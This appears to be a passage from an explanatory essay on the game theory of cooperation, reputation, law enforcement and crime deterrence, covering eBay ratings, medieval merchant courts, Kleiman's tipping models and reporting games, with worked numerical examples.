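The other weakness is retaliation. When both sides could rate each other on eBay, a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels studied transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found that the two sides' ratings were closely related. Sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and then answered at once, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers in this way, so only sellers receive ratings. This fits Ali and Miller's finding. A buyer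 who pays first has little opportunity to cheat, so the market loses little by having no record of buyers.

Where both sides can cheat, a record has to show more than what each person did. If you cheat a known cheat and your record shows only that you cheated, your next partner can't tell whether you are a crook or were punishing one. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, found that it is enough to also record how your partners behaved towards you. With such records, people who expect to go on trading for a long time can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, provided errors are rare.

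Cooperation is possible in far fewer cases if records show only a person's own actions. Clark and colleagues looked for arrangements in which no pair of partners could do better by jointly agreeing to cooperate. In these, cooperation requires ℓ to be greater than g, meaning that people lose more from being cheated than they gain by cheating. The merchants, with g at 1 and ℓ at 0.5, therefore could not cooperate at all. Ratings on eBay and Amazon Marketplace show only a person's own actions, while Airbnb also lets users look up the feedback that a person has left for others.

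### Why the stakes should be small

Some deals fail even when both sides act in good faith. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models a large community in which an honest deal succeeds with probability p and a deal in which anyone cheats always fails. When two people meet, each can see the other's past successes and failures, but not who caused the failures.

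The best arrangement found is a forgiving form of contagion. After a failure, a person stays in good standing with some probability and otherwise loses it permanently. People in good standing deal honestly with each other and cheat everyone else. When someone in good standing meets someone who isn't, their deal therefore fails, and the failure goes on both records. Innocent people can lose their good standing just by meeting someone who has already lost it. In a fixed partnership, a failure can end that partnership but doesn't spread to others.

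The table shows how much of the profit from perfect honesty remains when one honest deal in 20 fails. The figures are for people who expect to keep trading for a long time and who use the most forgiving punishment that still deters cheating.

| Gain from cheating (g) | Large community | Fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 96.3% |
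| 1 | 0% | 94.7% |

A community can sustain cooperation only if p is at least 4g/(1 + g)². If one honest deal in nine fails, the community cannot cooperate once g reaches 0.5. When g is 1, as it is for the merchants, any failures prevent community cooperation. The merchants can still do well by returning to the same partner every year.

Large communities usually offer more choice and more specialised goods, which can outweigh a small loss of trust. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement suits low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job, while high-stakes ones are better kept within fixed partnerships. This assumes that the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of an honest deal as the stakes rise, and that both sides can cheat. If only one side can, cheating need not spread, and a community may do as well as a fixed partnership.

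### How much a large group has to know

Gossip and ratings gather information that is scattered among many people, but in other groups nobody has enough information to begin with. For example, people can measure how much pollution a shared river carries to the sea, but not which of a thousand workshops released it.

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) calculates how much information a group needs to sustain cooperation, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If nobody ever made a mistake, one bit per round would be enough for a group of any size. A bell could ring whenever anyone cheated, and everyone could stop cooperating when they heard it. But if each person sometimes slips by accident, the bell in a large group rings nearly all the time, so it reveals almost nothing about whether you cheated.

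Let C be the number of bits the group learns about its members in each round. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation is impossible if (1 − δ)N/C is large, meaning that the information per person, C/N, is small compared with impatience, 1 − δ. At the same level of impatience, a group ten times larger therefore needs about ten times as much information.

Random inspections meet this requirement with close to the least possible effort. Suppose a guild of 1,000 merchants with δ at 0.99 opens some carts at random after each round and expels anyone caught cheating. An honest future is worth 99 to each merchant, so with g at 1, a 1% chance of inspection, or about ten carts a round, is just about enough to deter cheating. A guild of 10,000 has to open about a hundred carts a round, or it can still open ten if its members are ten times as patient.

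The guild also has to punish the right person. The patience that collective punishment requires grows exponentially with the size of the group, so Hume's thousand neighbours could not rely on the threat of abandoning their meadow. Larger groups can succeed by punishing individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel whose more than 7,000 members make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors its members' sales. Producers who break the rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can eventually lose their farms.

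Rewards alone may not achieve the same result. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) considered large groups in which some people never contribute to a public good. Voluntary contributions collapse even if the group can pay each contributor a reward. The group can still provide the good if it can penalize people who don't contribute, whether or not they agreed to the penalties.

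## What laws, courts and police add

A guild can expel a cheat, but someone who never meant to come back loses nothing by it. A government can still fine or imprison him. It also publishes rules that everybody can read, which may change what people expect of each other even before it punishes anyone.

### A fine for chaff

Suppose the merchants' town hires an inspector, who opens one cart in four and fines anyone who has sent chaff to an honest partner. If the fine is f and the chance of being caught is q, cheating an honest partner now gains g − qf on average instead of g. A fine of 2, twice the profit on an honest deal, lowers the merchants' g from 1 to 0.5, and their threshold for δ, g/(1 + g), from one half to one third. The merchants could not sustain honest trade when war cut δ to 0.45. With the fine they can, as long as each is at least 61% confident that the other will be honest.

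A fine of 6 lowers g to −0.5. A merchant who is sure that the other will send good cloth now does better by sending good grain, even if the two will never meet again. The single deal has become a stag hunt. Because a cheated merchant still loses 0.5, a merchant needs to be at least 50% confident that a stranger will be honest before trading honestly. If the inspector gives the fine to the victim, a cheated merchant gains 1 on average (1.5 in compensation minus the 0.5 loss), so honesty is best whatever the other merchant does.

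The town can save on inspections by raising the fine, but only if merchants can pay it. In theory, opening one cart in a hundred with a fine of 150 deters as well as opening one in four with a fine of 6. But no merchant could pay 150 years' profit, and one who owed that much would leave town.

### Why would the inspector open the cart?

A merchant caught with chaff owes a fine of 6, so he would rather bribe the inspector with 3 to ignore it. If merchants expect this, the fine is effectively 3, and it is zero if the inspector stays at home.

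The economist Kaushik Basu begins *The republic of beliefs* with a common complaint in developing countries, that laws look good on paper but nobody implements them. He argues that economists have left the police and judges out of the game. Once they are included, passing a law changes nobody's payoffs. The merchants can still send grain or chaff, the inspector can still look or look away, and the magistrate can still ignore a corrupt inspector. If they all act as before, they get what they got before. The law can only change what each of them expects the others to do, and the new behaviour will last only if it is an equilibrium. This means that merchants must gain by obeying when the inspector does his job, and the inspector must gain by doing it when the magistrate does hers.

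On this view, a law is a focal point, like noon at Grand Central Station. It picks out one of the equilibria that people could have reached without it. Traffic rules are the clearest example. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in September 1967, drivers had good reason to comply even if no police were watching, because anyone who stayed on the left risked a head-on collision.

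Fines fit this view too. A merchant who can rely on the inspector may treat the fine as a change in payoffs, but we still have to explain why the inspector is reliable. Basu's claim is harder to accept when a law comes with money. A council that hires ten inspectors and builds a jail has given the town options it did not have before. Basu could reply that voting for the money and guarding the jail are also moves in a larger game. That may be so, but it is true of every law, so it doesn't help us tell which laws will work.

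### A ruling that coordinates a boycott

Law may also work without police. Wolitzky describes a model by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast in which a seller deals with two buyers every year and sometimes gets a chance to short-change one of them. Suppose the seller makes a profit of 1 a year from each buyer, short-changing one saves him 1.5, and δ is 0.9. If only the victim stays away for the next year, the seller loses 0.9, which is less than he saved. If both buyers stay away, he loses 1.8, so he is better off not cheating. But the buyers can't talk to each other, so neither knows when the other has been cheated.

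Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that hears complaints and announces a public ruling. It can't punish the seller itself, but both buyers hear the same ruling, so they can use it to coordinate a boycott if the rulings are accurate enough.

The buyer who was not cheated also needs a reason to join the boycott, because she has to give up a year's purchases for someone else's sake. In the model, if she keeps buying, the others conclude that she no longer finds the rulings worth supporting. Nobody then expects another boycott, so the seller cheats whenever he can. Suppose she pays 1 for goods worth 2, and an unrestrained seller would send her something worthless one year in five. Joining the boycott costs her 0.6 on average. Deterring the seller saves her 0.4 a year from then on, which is worth 3.6 now. If she is sure that the other buyer will join, boycotting is worthwhile even if the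 rulings agree with her own idea of cheating only one time in six.

People will support rulings only if they expect to benefit from them later. Anyone must therefore be able to bring a complaint, and the rulings must stay much the same from year to year and not depend on who is judging. Legal philosophers usually list these qualities as part of the rule of law, and in this model they follow from the need for volunteers to enforce the rulings. According to Econlib, an economics website, the two authors also argue that the rule of law is stable only where private people do much of the enforcing. The model shows only that such an order is possible in a market with two buyers, where a boycott works only if both join. A seller with a thousand customers can expect some of them to ignore a boycott.

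### A judge with no constable

Medieval merchants are said to have developed their own commercial code, the law merchant, with merchants as judges. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how such judges could matter if a cheat could just go home. The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century, inspired the paper.

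In one model, no two traders meet twice and nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat. The model then adds a judge who keeps records but cannot seize anything. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment. After the deal, a victim who made this inquiry can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages if it is justified. The cheat may refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and from then on nobody deals honestly with the cheat.

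The damages must cost the cheat at least what he gained and be worth the victim's trouble in complaining. They must also cost the cheat less than his future trade is worth, or he won't pay. For the merchants, suppose again that g is 1 and δ is 0.75. Suppose also that an inquiry costs 0.2, a complaint costs 0.5, and half the value of any damages is lost in handing them over. The victim must receive at least 0.5, so the cheat must lose at least 1, which also cancels his gain. Future trade is worth 0.8 a deal after the cost of inquiries, or 2.4 in total. Any award that costs the cheat between 1 and 2.4 will work.

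The system can withstand much worse conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, inquiries use up a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit of a deal, and half of any damages is lost. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.9. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so nobody complains, and inquiries are the only regular expense. Traders pay for them because anyone who skips an inquiry can't complain later, so the other trader will cheat him.

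The judge may also be dishonest and threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader who won't pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues found an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because anyone who pays once can expect the same demand every time. A merchant who paid would do best to cheat on that one deal and leave, earning 1.8 minus the bribe. A merchant who refuses loses one deal but keeps future trade worth 2.4. The judge gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. It is harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a genuine judgment, because both of them gain, and the paper doesn't solve that problem.

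The model does not match the historical record well. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found from the records that the supposedly private judges were officials of the counts of Champagne, who had begun appointing them by the 1170s. By the 1260s these wardens could fine people, confiscate goods and imprison debtors. Merchants could also use the counts' ordinary courts, town courts and church courts, and appeal against the wardens' decisions. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that trade can flourish without public force. The model still explains why a court needs less force when people can look up who has defied it.

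### Guards instead of neighbours

Modern societies mostly leave punishment to specialists. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), Acemoglu and Wolitzky asked when this is better than threatening that everybody will stop cooperating. The enforcers in their model are ordinary people who find punishing unpleasant or dangerous, so they need a reason to do it.

Suppose nine villagers each choose how much work to put into shared projects. Work that costs a villager x gives each of the others 1.5√x. The ideal amount is 36 each, but the villagers are impatient (δ is only 0.25). If they all stop working for good once anyone shirks, the most they can sustain is 9 each. Suppose instead that one of them stops working and becomes a guard, who can inflict a loss of 1 on a shirker for every 1 he spends. If the guard ever fails to punish, everyone stops working. The other eight can then sustain 16 each.

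The guard's threat is stronger because he has more to lose by not carrying it out. A villager who shirks under the old arrangement loses the others' help but also saves his own effort in every later round. A guard who fails to punish saves the effort of one punishment and loses everything the village would have given him from then on. The village's total gain rises from 243 to 256 a round, although one fewer person is working. With the same δ, a village of six or fewer would do better to keep everyone at work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove more generally that enforcers are worth having when the group is large, when its members are patient or when punishing takes little effort.

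When a guard punishes shirkers, having the neighbours also stop helping for a while can weaken the total punishment, because the guard benefits from their work too. If the seven others stopped for one round, the shirker would lose 10.5, but the guard would be willing to give up 10.5 less to punish him. If each unit the guard gives up takes exactly one unit from the shirker, the two effects cancel out. If it takes more, the total punishment is weaker, and if it takes less, the total is stronger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why societies with weak enforcement also rely on shunning and shame.

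Guards also make mistakes less dangerous. Suppose each person makes a mistake one time in a hundred. Under community punishment, a single villager's mistake is enough to end cooperation. With a guard, cooperation ends only if the guard also mistakenly fails to punish the villager. Both mistakes happen together about one time in ten thousand for each villager.

The guard stays honest because he benefits from a village that works and because the villagers would stop cooperating if he failed them. The same threat can keep him from robbing people, if they can see him do it. In a larger society, senior officers can punish junior ones, so cooperation doesn't collapse every time a constable takes a bribe. But only the public can punish whoever is at the top.

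### Who restrains the ruler

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast argues that a ruler can abuse one group of citizens as long as the others stand by, because citizens can remove the ruler only if they act together.

Suppose a king can rob either the merchants or the farmers of 3 a year. Resisting costs each group 1 and works only if both groups resist. When the king robs the merchants, the farmers lose 1 that year by helping. But if they don't help, the king will rob one group or the other every year, and the farmers will lose an average of 1.5 a year. If the farmers are sure that the merchants will resist too, helping is worthwhile when δ is at least 0.4. With δ at 0.75, they need to be only about 22% confident of that. So the groups face a stag hunt, and the king can prevent them from cooperating by robbing only the merchants and giving the farmers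 a share.

The groups may also disagree about what counts as robbery. The merchants may regard a new tax as theft while the farmers think it overdue. Weingast argued that constitutions help by stating in advance which acts everyone should resist. His main example is England, where the two main political parties could not agree on the limits of royal power until James II alienated both. They joined to replace him in 1688 and listed the abuses that no later monarch could commit. No army enforced the list, but each party now knew which royal acts the other would help it resist.

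The end of the Champagne fairs shows what can happen to victims without such allies. The counts had protected foreign merchants because the fairs made the counts rich. After 1285 the fairs belonged to the king of France, Philip IV, who wanted money and was soon at war with Flanders. His officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the fair of January 1297 and sold their goods, and Italian merchants repeatedly had to pay to go on trading. Edwards and Ogilvie report that the tax yield of the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. The merchants could defend themselves only by leaving, and although this punished the king, it didn't stop him.

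Powerful people sometimes accept limits for their own benefit. Wolitzky describes a 2021 model he built with Acemoglu, in which an elite is partly immune from punishment and can choose to give up some of that immunity. Giving it up commits the elite to contributing more, which gives everyone else a greater reason to contribute. But the better the state is at coercing ordinary people, the less the elite needs their goodwill, so a stronger police force can make equality before the law less likely.

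### Force or expectations?

The threat of prison can deter theft where an announcement alone would not. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an announcement leaves cheating as profitable as before. But a penalty also depends on expectations, because somebody has to report the theft, arrest the thief and convict him, and each of them may do so only because they expect the others to do their part.

Penalties and expectations can also reinforce each other. In a model by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing, which Wolitzky also describes, a court can impose only a limited fine for cheating in the market, but news of the conviction may reach the cheat's own community, which then shuns him. If the fine is 0.4, the news has a 30% chance of reaching his community, and being shunned is as bad as a fine of 3, the expected penalty is 1.3 (0.4 + 0.3 × 3). That is enough to keep merchants honest, although the fine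 alone is less than half of what they gain by cheating.

A few experiments separate the two effects. Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler (2005) had pairs play a game in which each player wanted the other to back down and both did badly if neither did. Players tended to follow a message that pointed to one of the two peaceful outcomes, although it favoured one player and carried no penalty. They did so even when a random device had chosen the message, but it had more influence when it came from a person selected on merit. This is good evidence that an announcement can settle a dispute when both sides most want to avoid a fight.

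Public goods are a harder test, because people gain by free-riding even when everyone expects the others to contribute. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld (2006) compared a penalty large enough to make free-riding unprofitable with one that was too small. The large penalty secured compliance, but the small one did not when the experimenters imposed it. When the players voted for the small penalty, contributions were much higher, apparently because the vote led people to expect that others would contribute. Groups that vote for a rule may also be more cooperative to begin with.

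Similarly, the messages in the experiment by Boczoń and colleagues did very little when cooperation was barely an equilibrium. Announcements therefore seem to work best on people who already have some reason to comply, and a thief with no stake in the neighbourhood may have none. The laboratory results probably also exaggerate what a written penalty can do in a town, because the experimenters collected every fine and nobody could bribe them, while a town inspector has to decide each morning whether to open the carts.

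## Why the same place can have high or low crime

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker assumed that criminals reason like the merchant who weighed a fine of 6 against a one-in-four chance of inspection. In his model, as summarised in *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, people commit a crime when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the punishment. If neither changes, the crime rate doesn't change either.

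In the model, stricter enforcement leads to more punishment up to a point and then suddenly to none, a result the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005) worked out in *When Brute Force Fails*. Suppose a commuter saves 10 a day by parking illegally and a ticket costs 30. If one illegally parked car in ten gets a ticket, parking illegally costs 3 a day on average, so the commuter does it every day and gets about ten tickets in 100 days. If the chance rises to three in ten, the average cost is 9, so the commuter still parks illegally every day and now gets about 30 tickets. At four in ten, the average cost is 12, so the commuter parks legally and gets no tickets. With many different commuters, the total number of tickets rises and falls more gradually.

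In Becker's model, as in the merchants' town, a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of being caught. Kleiman and Hollander, in *Reducing Crime by Shrinking the Prison Headcount*, doubt that this works for prison, because the last five years of a ten-year sentence are at least five years away. To an offender with a δ of 0.75 a year, a ten-year sentence is only about 24% worse than a five-year one.

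### Two offenders and one punishment

The chance of being caught, which Becker's offender treats as fixed, in practice also depends on how many other people are breaking the law. An inspector who can open ten carts a day will miss most of the cheats if a hundred come through.

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kleiman gave a two-person example. Al and Bob each lose 10 by obeying a rule and 15 if punished for breaking it, but the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each has an even chance of being punished, so each loses 7.50 on average. The table gives the payoffs for either man.

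| | Other obeys | Other violates |
|---|---|---|
| **You obey** | −10 | −10 |
| **You violate** | −15 | −7.50 |

If both people choose at the same time, there are two equilibria. In one, both obey, because anyone who violates alone is certain to be punished. In the other, both violate, because obeying costs 10 and the expected penalty for violating is only 7.50. If the other person violates with probability q, the expected penalty for violating is 15 − 7.5q, which is less than the cost of obeying only if q is more than two thirds. Obeying is therefore risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice when the other person is equally likely to obey or violate.

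However, Al and Bob both prefer the lawless equilibrium, where each loses 7.50 instead of 10, so they are not in a stag hunt. Talking beforehand would only help them agree to break the rule. If Al moves first, he breaks the rule because he knows Bob will then do the same.

This changes if each also suffers from the other's offence, as when two neighbours burgle each other's houses. The harm doesn't affect either man's best response to the other's choice, because he suffers it whatever he does, but it makes mutual violation worse for both. If the harm is more than 2.50, each loses more than 10 when both violate, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If Al moves first, he now obeys, and Bob then obeys too.

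The authorities could remove the lawless equilibrium if they had the capacity to punish both men. Both would then obey, so nobody would be punished. They can get the same result without extra capacity by announcing that if both men violate, they will punish Al. Al then loses 15 by violating, whatever Bob does, so he obeys. Bob can see that he would be the only violator and would be punished, so he obeys too. In theory, the same method works for a list of any length, since nobody wants to be the first violator on it.

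A long list can break down, though, if people sometimes violate by mistake. Bob escapes punishment if Al violates, so he should obey only if he is at least two-thirds sure that Al will. If each person is 95% likely to obey, the chance that the first eight all obey is only 66%, so the ninth does better by violating. If the authorities could punish two people instead of one, everyone up to the 24th person would do better by obeying. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2022), in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, found that ranking people can make high compliance the only rational outcome, but only when nobody makes such mistakes.

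### A car park that tips

Kleiman's larger example has 1,000 commuters and one ticket-writer, who can write 100 tickets a day. As before, parking legally costs 10 and a ticket costs 30. If all 1,000 park illegally, each pays an average of 3 a day in tickets, so nobody has a reason to stop. If all park legally, a single driver who parks illegally is sure to get a ticket. The tipping point between these equilibria is 300 illegally parked cars, where the average cost of parking illegally is exactly 10. Above 300, legal parkers have a reason to start parking illegally, and below 300, illegal parkers have a reason to stop.

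Four ticket-writers can end the illegal parking because they raise its average cost to 12. As drivers give up, the rest face a higher risk of a ticket, which reaches 50% when 800 are left. Once fewer than 300 cars are parked illegally, three of the ticket-writers can move to another car park, and the one who stays can keep order. Drivers could overwhelm that ticket-writer only if hundreds of them broke the rule on the same day, which is one reason riots are dangerous.

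A single ticket-writer can also stop the illegal parking by always starting at the front of the car park. The 100 drivers nearest the front are then certain to get a ticket. When 20 of them stop parking there, the next 20 cars become certain to get one, and the zone where a ticket is certain gradually spreads to the back. A sign announcing the zone speeds this up, because drivers who believe it leave before they get a ticket. Kleiman warns against threatening more than the ticket-writer can deliver, since drivers who have seen through one bluff will ignore the next warning.

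In 2009 Kleiman and Beau Kilmer used game theory and computer simulations to show that these results hold more generally. More capacity to punish can reduce both offences and punishments. A temporary increase can have a lasting effect if it moves a place from high crime to low crime. Concentrating punishment on some offenders first, and moving on to others as they stop, can make the increase unnecessary. According to the abstract quoted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), this concentrated approach takes less punishment than spreading penalties at random, especially if warnings come first.

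This can happen even if offenders don't calculate. In a simulation from Kleiman's later book, recreated in samil's *Crime - punishment simulator*, a probation officer can punish at most eight people a week. Each probationer becomes more likely to offend after getting away with an offence and less likely after being punished. If five people offend in a week, the officer punishes them all, and all five become less likely to offend again. If 30 offend, the officer can punish only eight, and the other 22 become more likely to offend again.

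Limited capacity also affects how harsh penalties should be. By Becker's reasoning, every offence should carry the maximum penalty, because harsh penalties reduce the need for detection. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, studied two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one of them, whichever seems to have committed the worse crime. Suppose a serious crime is worth 8 to the offender, a lesser one is worth 4, and both carry a penalty of 15. If both people commit serious crimes, each has an even chance of being penalised and gains 0.5 on average. Someone who switched to the lesser crime might cut their chance of investigation to one in three, but would lose 1 on average, so the crime wave continues.

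If the authority cuts the penalty for the lesser crime to 9, switching to it is worth 1, and one of the two people switches. The other now has a two-in-three chance of being investigated for a serious crime and does better to commit no crime. The person who switched then does better to stop as well. Bond and Hagerty prove that some such reduction always helps during a crime wave. When crime is low, it often does more harm than good, because it tempts people who would otherwise commit no crime.

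### Imitation and contagion

People may also offend because others around them do, even if their chance of punishment stays the same. The economists Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman argued in 1996 that crime rates vary too much from place to place for people to be deciding independently. Suppose each of a city's 100,000 residents has a 5% chance of committing a crime in a given year. If they decide independently, the number of offenders will nearly always be within about 140 of 5,000. If they are in groups of 100 and everyone in a group copies one member, the number can be 1,400 higher or lower than 5,000.

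Glaeser and colleagues found the strongest signs of such influence in petty crimes like larceny and car theft, weaker signs in assault, burglary and robbery, and almost none in murder and rape. Cities may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which would make imitation look more important than it is. Imitation can also make crime rates erratic without creating two stable levels, so this evidence supports influence between people more than it supports tipping.

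*Modeling the Underlying Dynamics of the Spread of Crime* (McMillon, Simon and Morenoff, 2014) applies the mathematics of infectious disease to crime. In its models, people move between obeying the law, committing crimes and being in prison, and contact with active offenders draws others into crime. As in an epidemic, crime spreads when each offender recruits more than one other person on average. Suppose each offender recruits 0.3 people a year in a town where almost everyone else obeys the law. If offenders stay active for three years, each recruits 0.9 others and crime dies out. If they stay active for four years, each recruits 1.2 and crime spreads. In the simplest version of the model, it then levels off with about one person in six committing crimes.

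The epidemic threshold differs from the one in the car park. The car park can be full of illegally parked cars or free of them under the same rules, while crime in the epidemic model crosses its threshold only if something changes how fast offenders recruit others or stop offending. Crime can also change gradually, because a reproduction number slightly above one produces only a little crime.

The models contained no data, but they suggested that imprisoning more first-time offenders can increase crime if people who leave prison often offend again. McMillon, Morenoff and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamical systems analysis of criminal behavior*, fitted a related model to a long-running survey of young Americans' offences and arrests. They estimated that more first-time arrests would raise crime in the long run in every group they studied, while more arrests of people with a record would make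 little difference. Many people who have never been arrested stop offending on their own, and many who have been arrested offend again. The calculation changes one rate at a time, so it leaves out the deterrent effect of a higher risk of arrest. It also leaves out contagion, so it does not test whether crime tips between low and high levels.

### Residents who decide whether to talk

In *Gang Behavior, Law Enforcement, and Community Values*, the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argue that the main deterrent to crime is the presence of people who know what is going on and are prepared to report it to the police. Residents may hate a local gang but fear its revenge. When deciding whether to report it, they also consider whether a worse gang would take its place, whether the penalties are fair and whether they trust the police.

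In Akerlof and Yellen's model, a gang commits as much crime as it can without driving residents to the police. For example, a teenage gang member in Los Angeles called Duck sold pills to schoolchildren, and kept selling to them after their parents complained to the gang's leaders. The other members beat him so badly that he couldn't do anything for two weeks, and he stopped. He later said that a gang without the community on its side would eventually have to shut down.

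Harsher penalties can increase crime. If residents think a sentence is too severe, they become less willing to report the gang, and it can commit more crime before anyone reports it. Residents also put up with a gang that is no worse than those in nearby areas. If every neighbourhood judges its own gang by the others, crime can keep rising everywhere.

Reporting can also produce two equilibria. If few people report crimes, the police solve few of them, so reporting seems pointless and dangerous, but if many people report, the police are effective and reporting is worthwhile. Fairness can have the same effect, because police who get little help from residents arrest more innocent people, which makes residents less willing to help. So can profits, if a gang that earns more from crime has more reason to take revenge on informers.

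Akerlof and Yellen's example is Sicily, where landowners hired members of the Mafia as overseers to protect their estates from other violent men. Peasants kept quiet because the landowners had influence in the courts and the overseers took revenge. In 1924 a prosecutor rounded up Mafia members in large groups. Landowners found they could do without the overseers, and peasants were no longer afraid to report crimes. After the Allied invasion in 1943 the old system returned at once. This fits the idea of two equilibria, but the invasion also changed who governed the island, so conditions differed before and after.

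### Thieves who report thieves

McBride, Kendall and colleagues (2015) model theft and reporting together in *Crime, punishment, and evolution in an adversarial game*. People meet in random pairs, and one person in each pair can steal from the other. The victim can then report the theft, and the chance of a conviction equals the share of the population who would report.

Suppose a thief takes goods worth 100 to the owner and 40 to himself. If a court convicts him, he pays the owner 100 and a fine of 60. If the victim reports him and he goes free, the victim loses another 50 to revenge. Let r be the share of people who report. A victim who stays silent loses 100, while one who reports loses 150 with probability 1 − r and otherwise nothing, so reporting is better than staying silent if r is more than one third. A conviction requires a victim who reports and enough support from others, so its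 probability is r². The thief gains 40 − 160r² on average, so stealing is profitable if r is less than one half.

McBride and colleagues identify one equilibrium in which everyone is honest and would report a theft, and another in which everyone steals and nobody reports. In their game, a victim has more reason to report when others do too, whereas in the public goods game each person would rather leave punishment to others.

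People who steal but also report thefts against themselves, whom the researchers call Informants, can lead a population from the high-crime equilibrium to the low-crime one. In the example, when 40% of people report, stealing and reporting are both worthwhile, so more thieves start to report. Once more than half of the population reports, stealing is no longer worthwhile. If only 20% report, reporting isn't worthwhile, and a few Informants cannot start the process. Informants also help to keep crime low. When nobody steals, people can lose the habit of reporting without noticing. In the example, theft returns when reporting falls below one half, but victims still have reason to report at that point, and the extra reports soon end the theft.

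McBride and colleagues therefore recommend punishments that are not too severe. With a fine of 1,500, stealing would be profitable only if fewer than about 16% of people reported thefts. Theft might disappear for a long time while reporting declined. By the time theft returned, so few people would report it that a victim would not gain by doing so.

D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues (2013), in *Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested the game in 16 sessions with students at the University of California, Irvine. In most sessions, nearly everyone was assigned to steal and stay silent for the first five rounds, after which the students could choose. In all 12 sessions where students could steal and also report, the group reached low crime or was moving towards it at the end. In all four sessions without that option, crime ended up high. In one of these, the share of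 students who were honest and willing to report fell from 72% in the eighth round to 6% in the twentieth.

Removing a different option, being honest but silent, still allowed low crime, so the result wasn't simply due to having fewer choices. But the computer made convictions more likely as more students reported, whereas a real police force might ignore reports or arrest the informer. The experiment shows that people can leave a high-crime equilibrium when reporting works as the model assumes. It suggests that the police should make it safe for people with something to hide to report crimes committed against them.

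### How to recognise tipping

*The propensity for disobedience* (Crokidakis, 2026) compares two models of how rule-breaking changes. In the model with tipping, breaking a rule brings less disapproval when many others break it. In one example, nearly everyone breaks the rule if the chance of punishment is below 6%, and nearly everyone obeys if it is above 24%. Between those values, either situation can last. If nearly everyone in a town breaks the rule, raising the chance from 5% to 20% would change little, but raising it past 24% would cause a sudden shift to nearly everyone obeying. The town could then lower the chance to 10% and nearly everyone would still obey.

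In the other model, breaking the rule becomes less attractive as more people do it, as it might if thieves ran out of things to steal. Offending then falls gradually as enforcement increases and rises again when enforcement is relaxed. Tipping, by contrast, should produce sudden changes, effects that outlast their causes and very different crime rates in similar places.

Real crime statistics can show all of these for other reasons. McMillon and colleagues describe Alfred Blumstein's account of the rise in youth violence in the United States in the 1980s. In his account, the arrival of crack cocaine led dealers to arm themselves, and then neighbours who had nothing to do with drugs did the same. Guns spreading from person to person is the kind of feedback that tipping requires, but the rise began with a change in conditions.

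Lasting effects are ambiguous too, because crime can respond slowly to a change in the law even if people's decisions don't depend on each other's. *Dynamics of Deterrence* (2026), a macroeconomic study with nearly the same title as Kleiman and Kilmer's article, reports evidence that people's past choices about crime and work limit how much they respond to a new policy. For example, someone who turned to crime at 18, when laws were lenient, may find it hard to get a job at 30, after the laws have become strict.

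A field experiment supports the idea of concentrating limited enforcement, although it concerned taxes rather than crime. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, worked with a district of Lima where officials could not pursue everyone who owed property tax. They ranked taxpayers by expected revenue for the effort involved, and sent threats in small batches so that each threat was credible. When people paid, the officials used the time saved to threaten the next batch.

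The experiment covered 13,432 taxpayers, and a model fitted to the results suggests that the method would raise revenue by roughly 10% with the same number of collection actions. That is a useful gain for a city with few tax collectors, but much smaller than the change between equilibria in Kleiman's car park. If the district had switched equilibria, most people would pay on time and keep doing so after the officials stopped ranking them.

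## What has lowered crime, and by how much

A fall in crime after a city hires more police fits both Becker's account of the lone offender and Kleiman's coordination account, in which a place can tip from high crime to low. Only Kleiman's account predicts that crime will stay low after the extra police leave. Researchers can usually measure how much crime fell more easily than they can tell which account explains it.

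### Extra police

Cities may hire police because crime is rising, which can make police look ineffective. Errors in counts of officers also hide part of any effect. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems with records from 242 large US cities between 1981 and 2018. One method checks each city's count of officers against a second, separate count. The other uses federal hiring grants, which enlarged some forces for reasons that had little to do with local crime.

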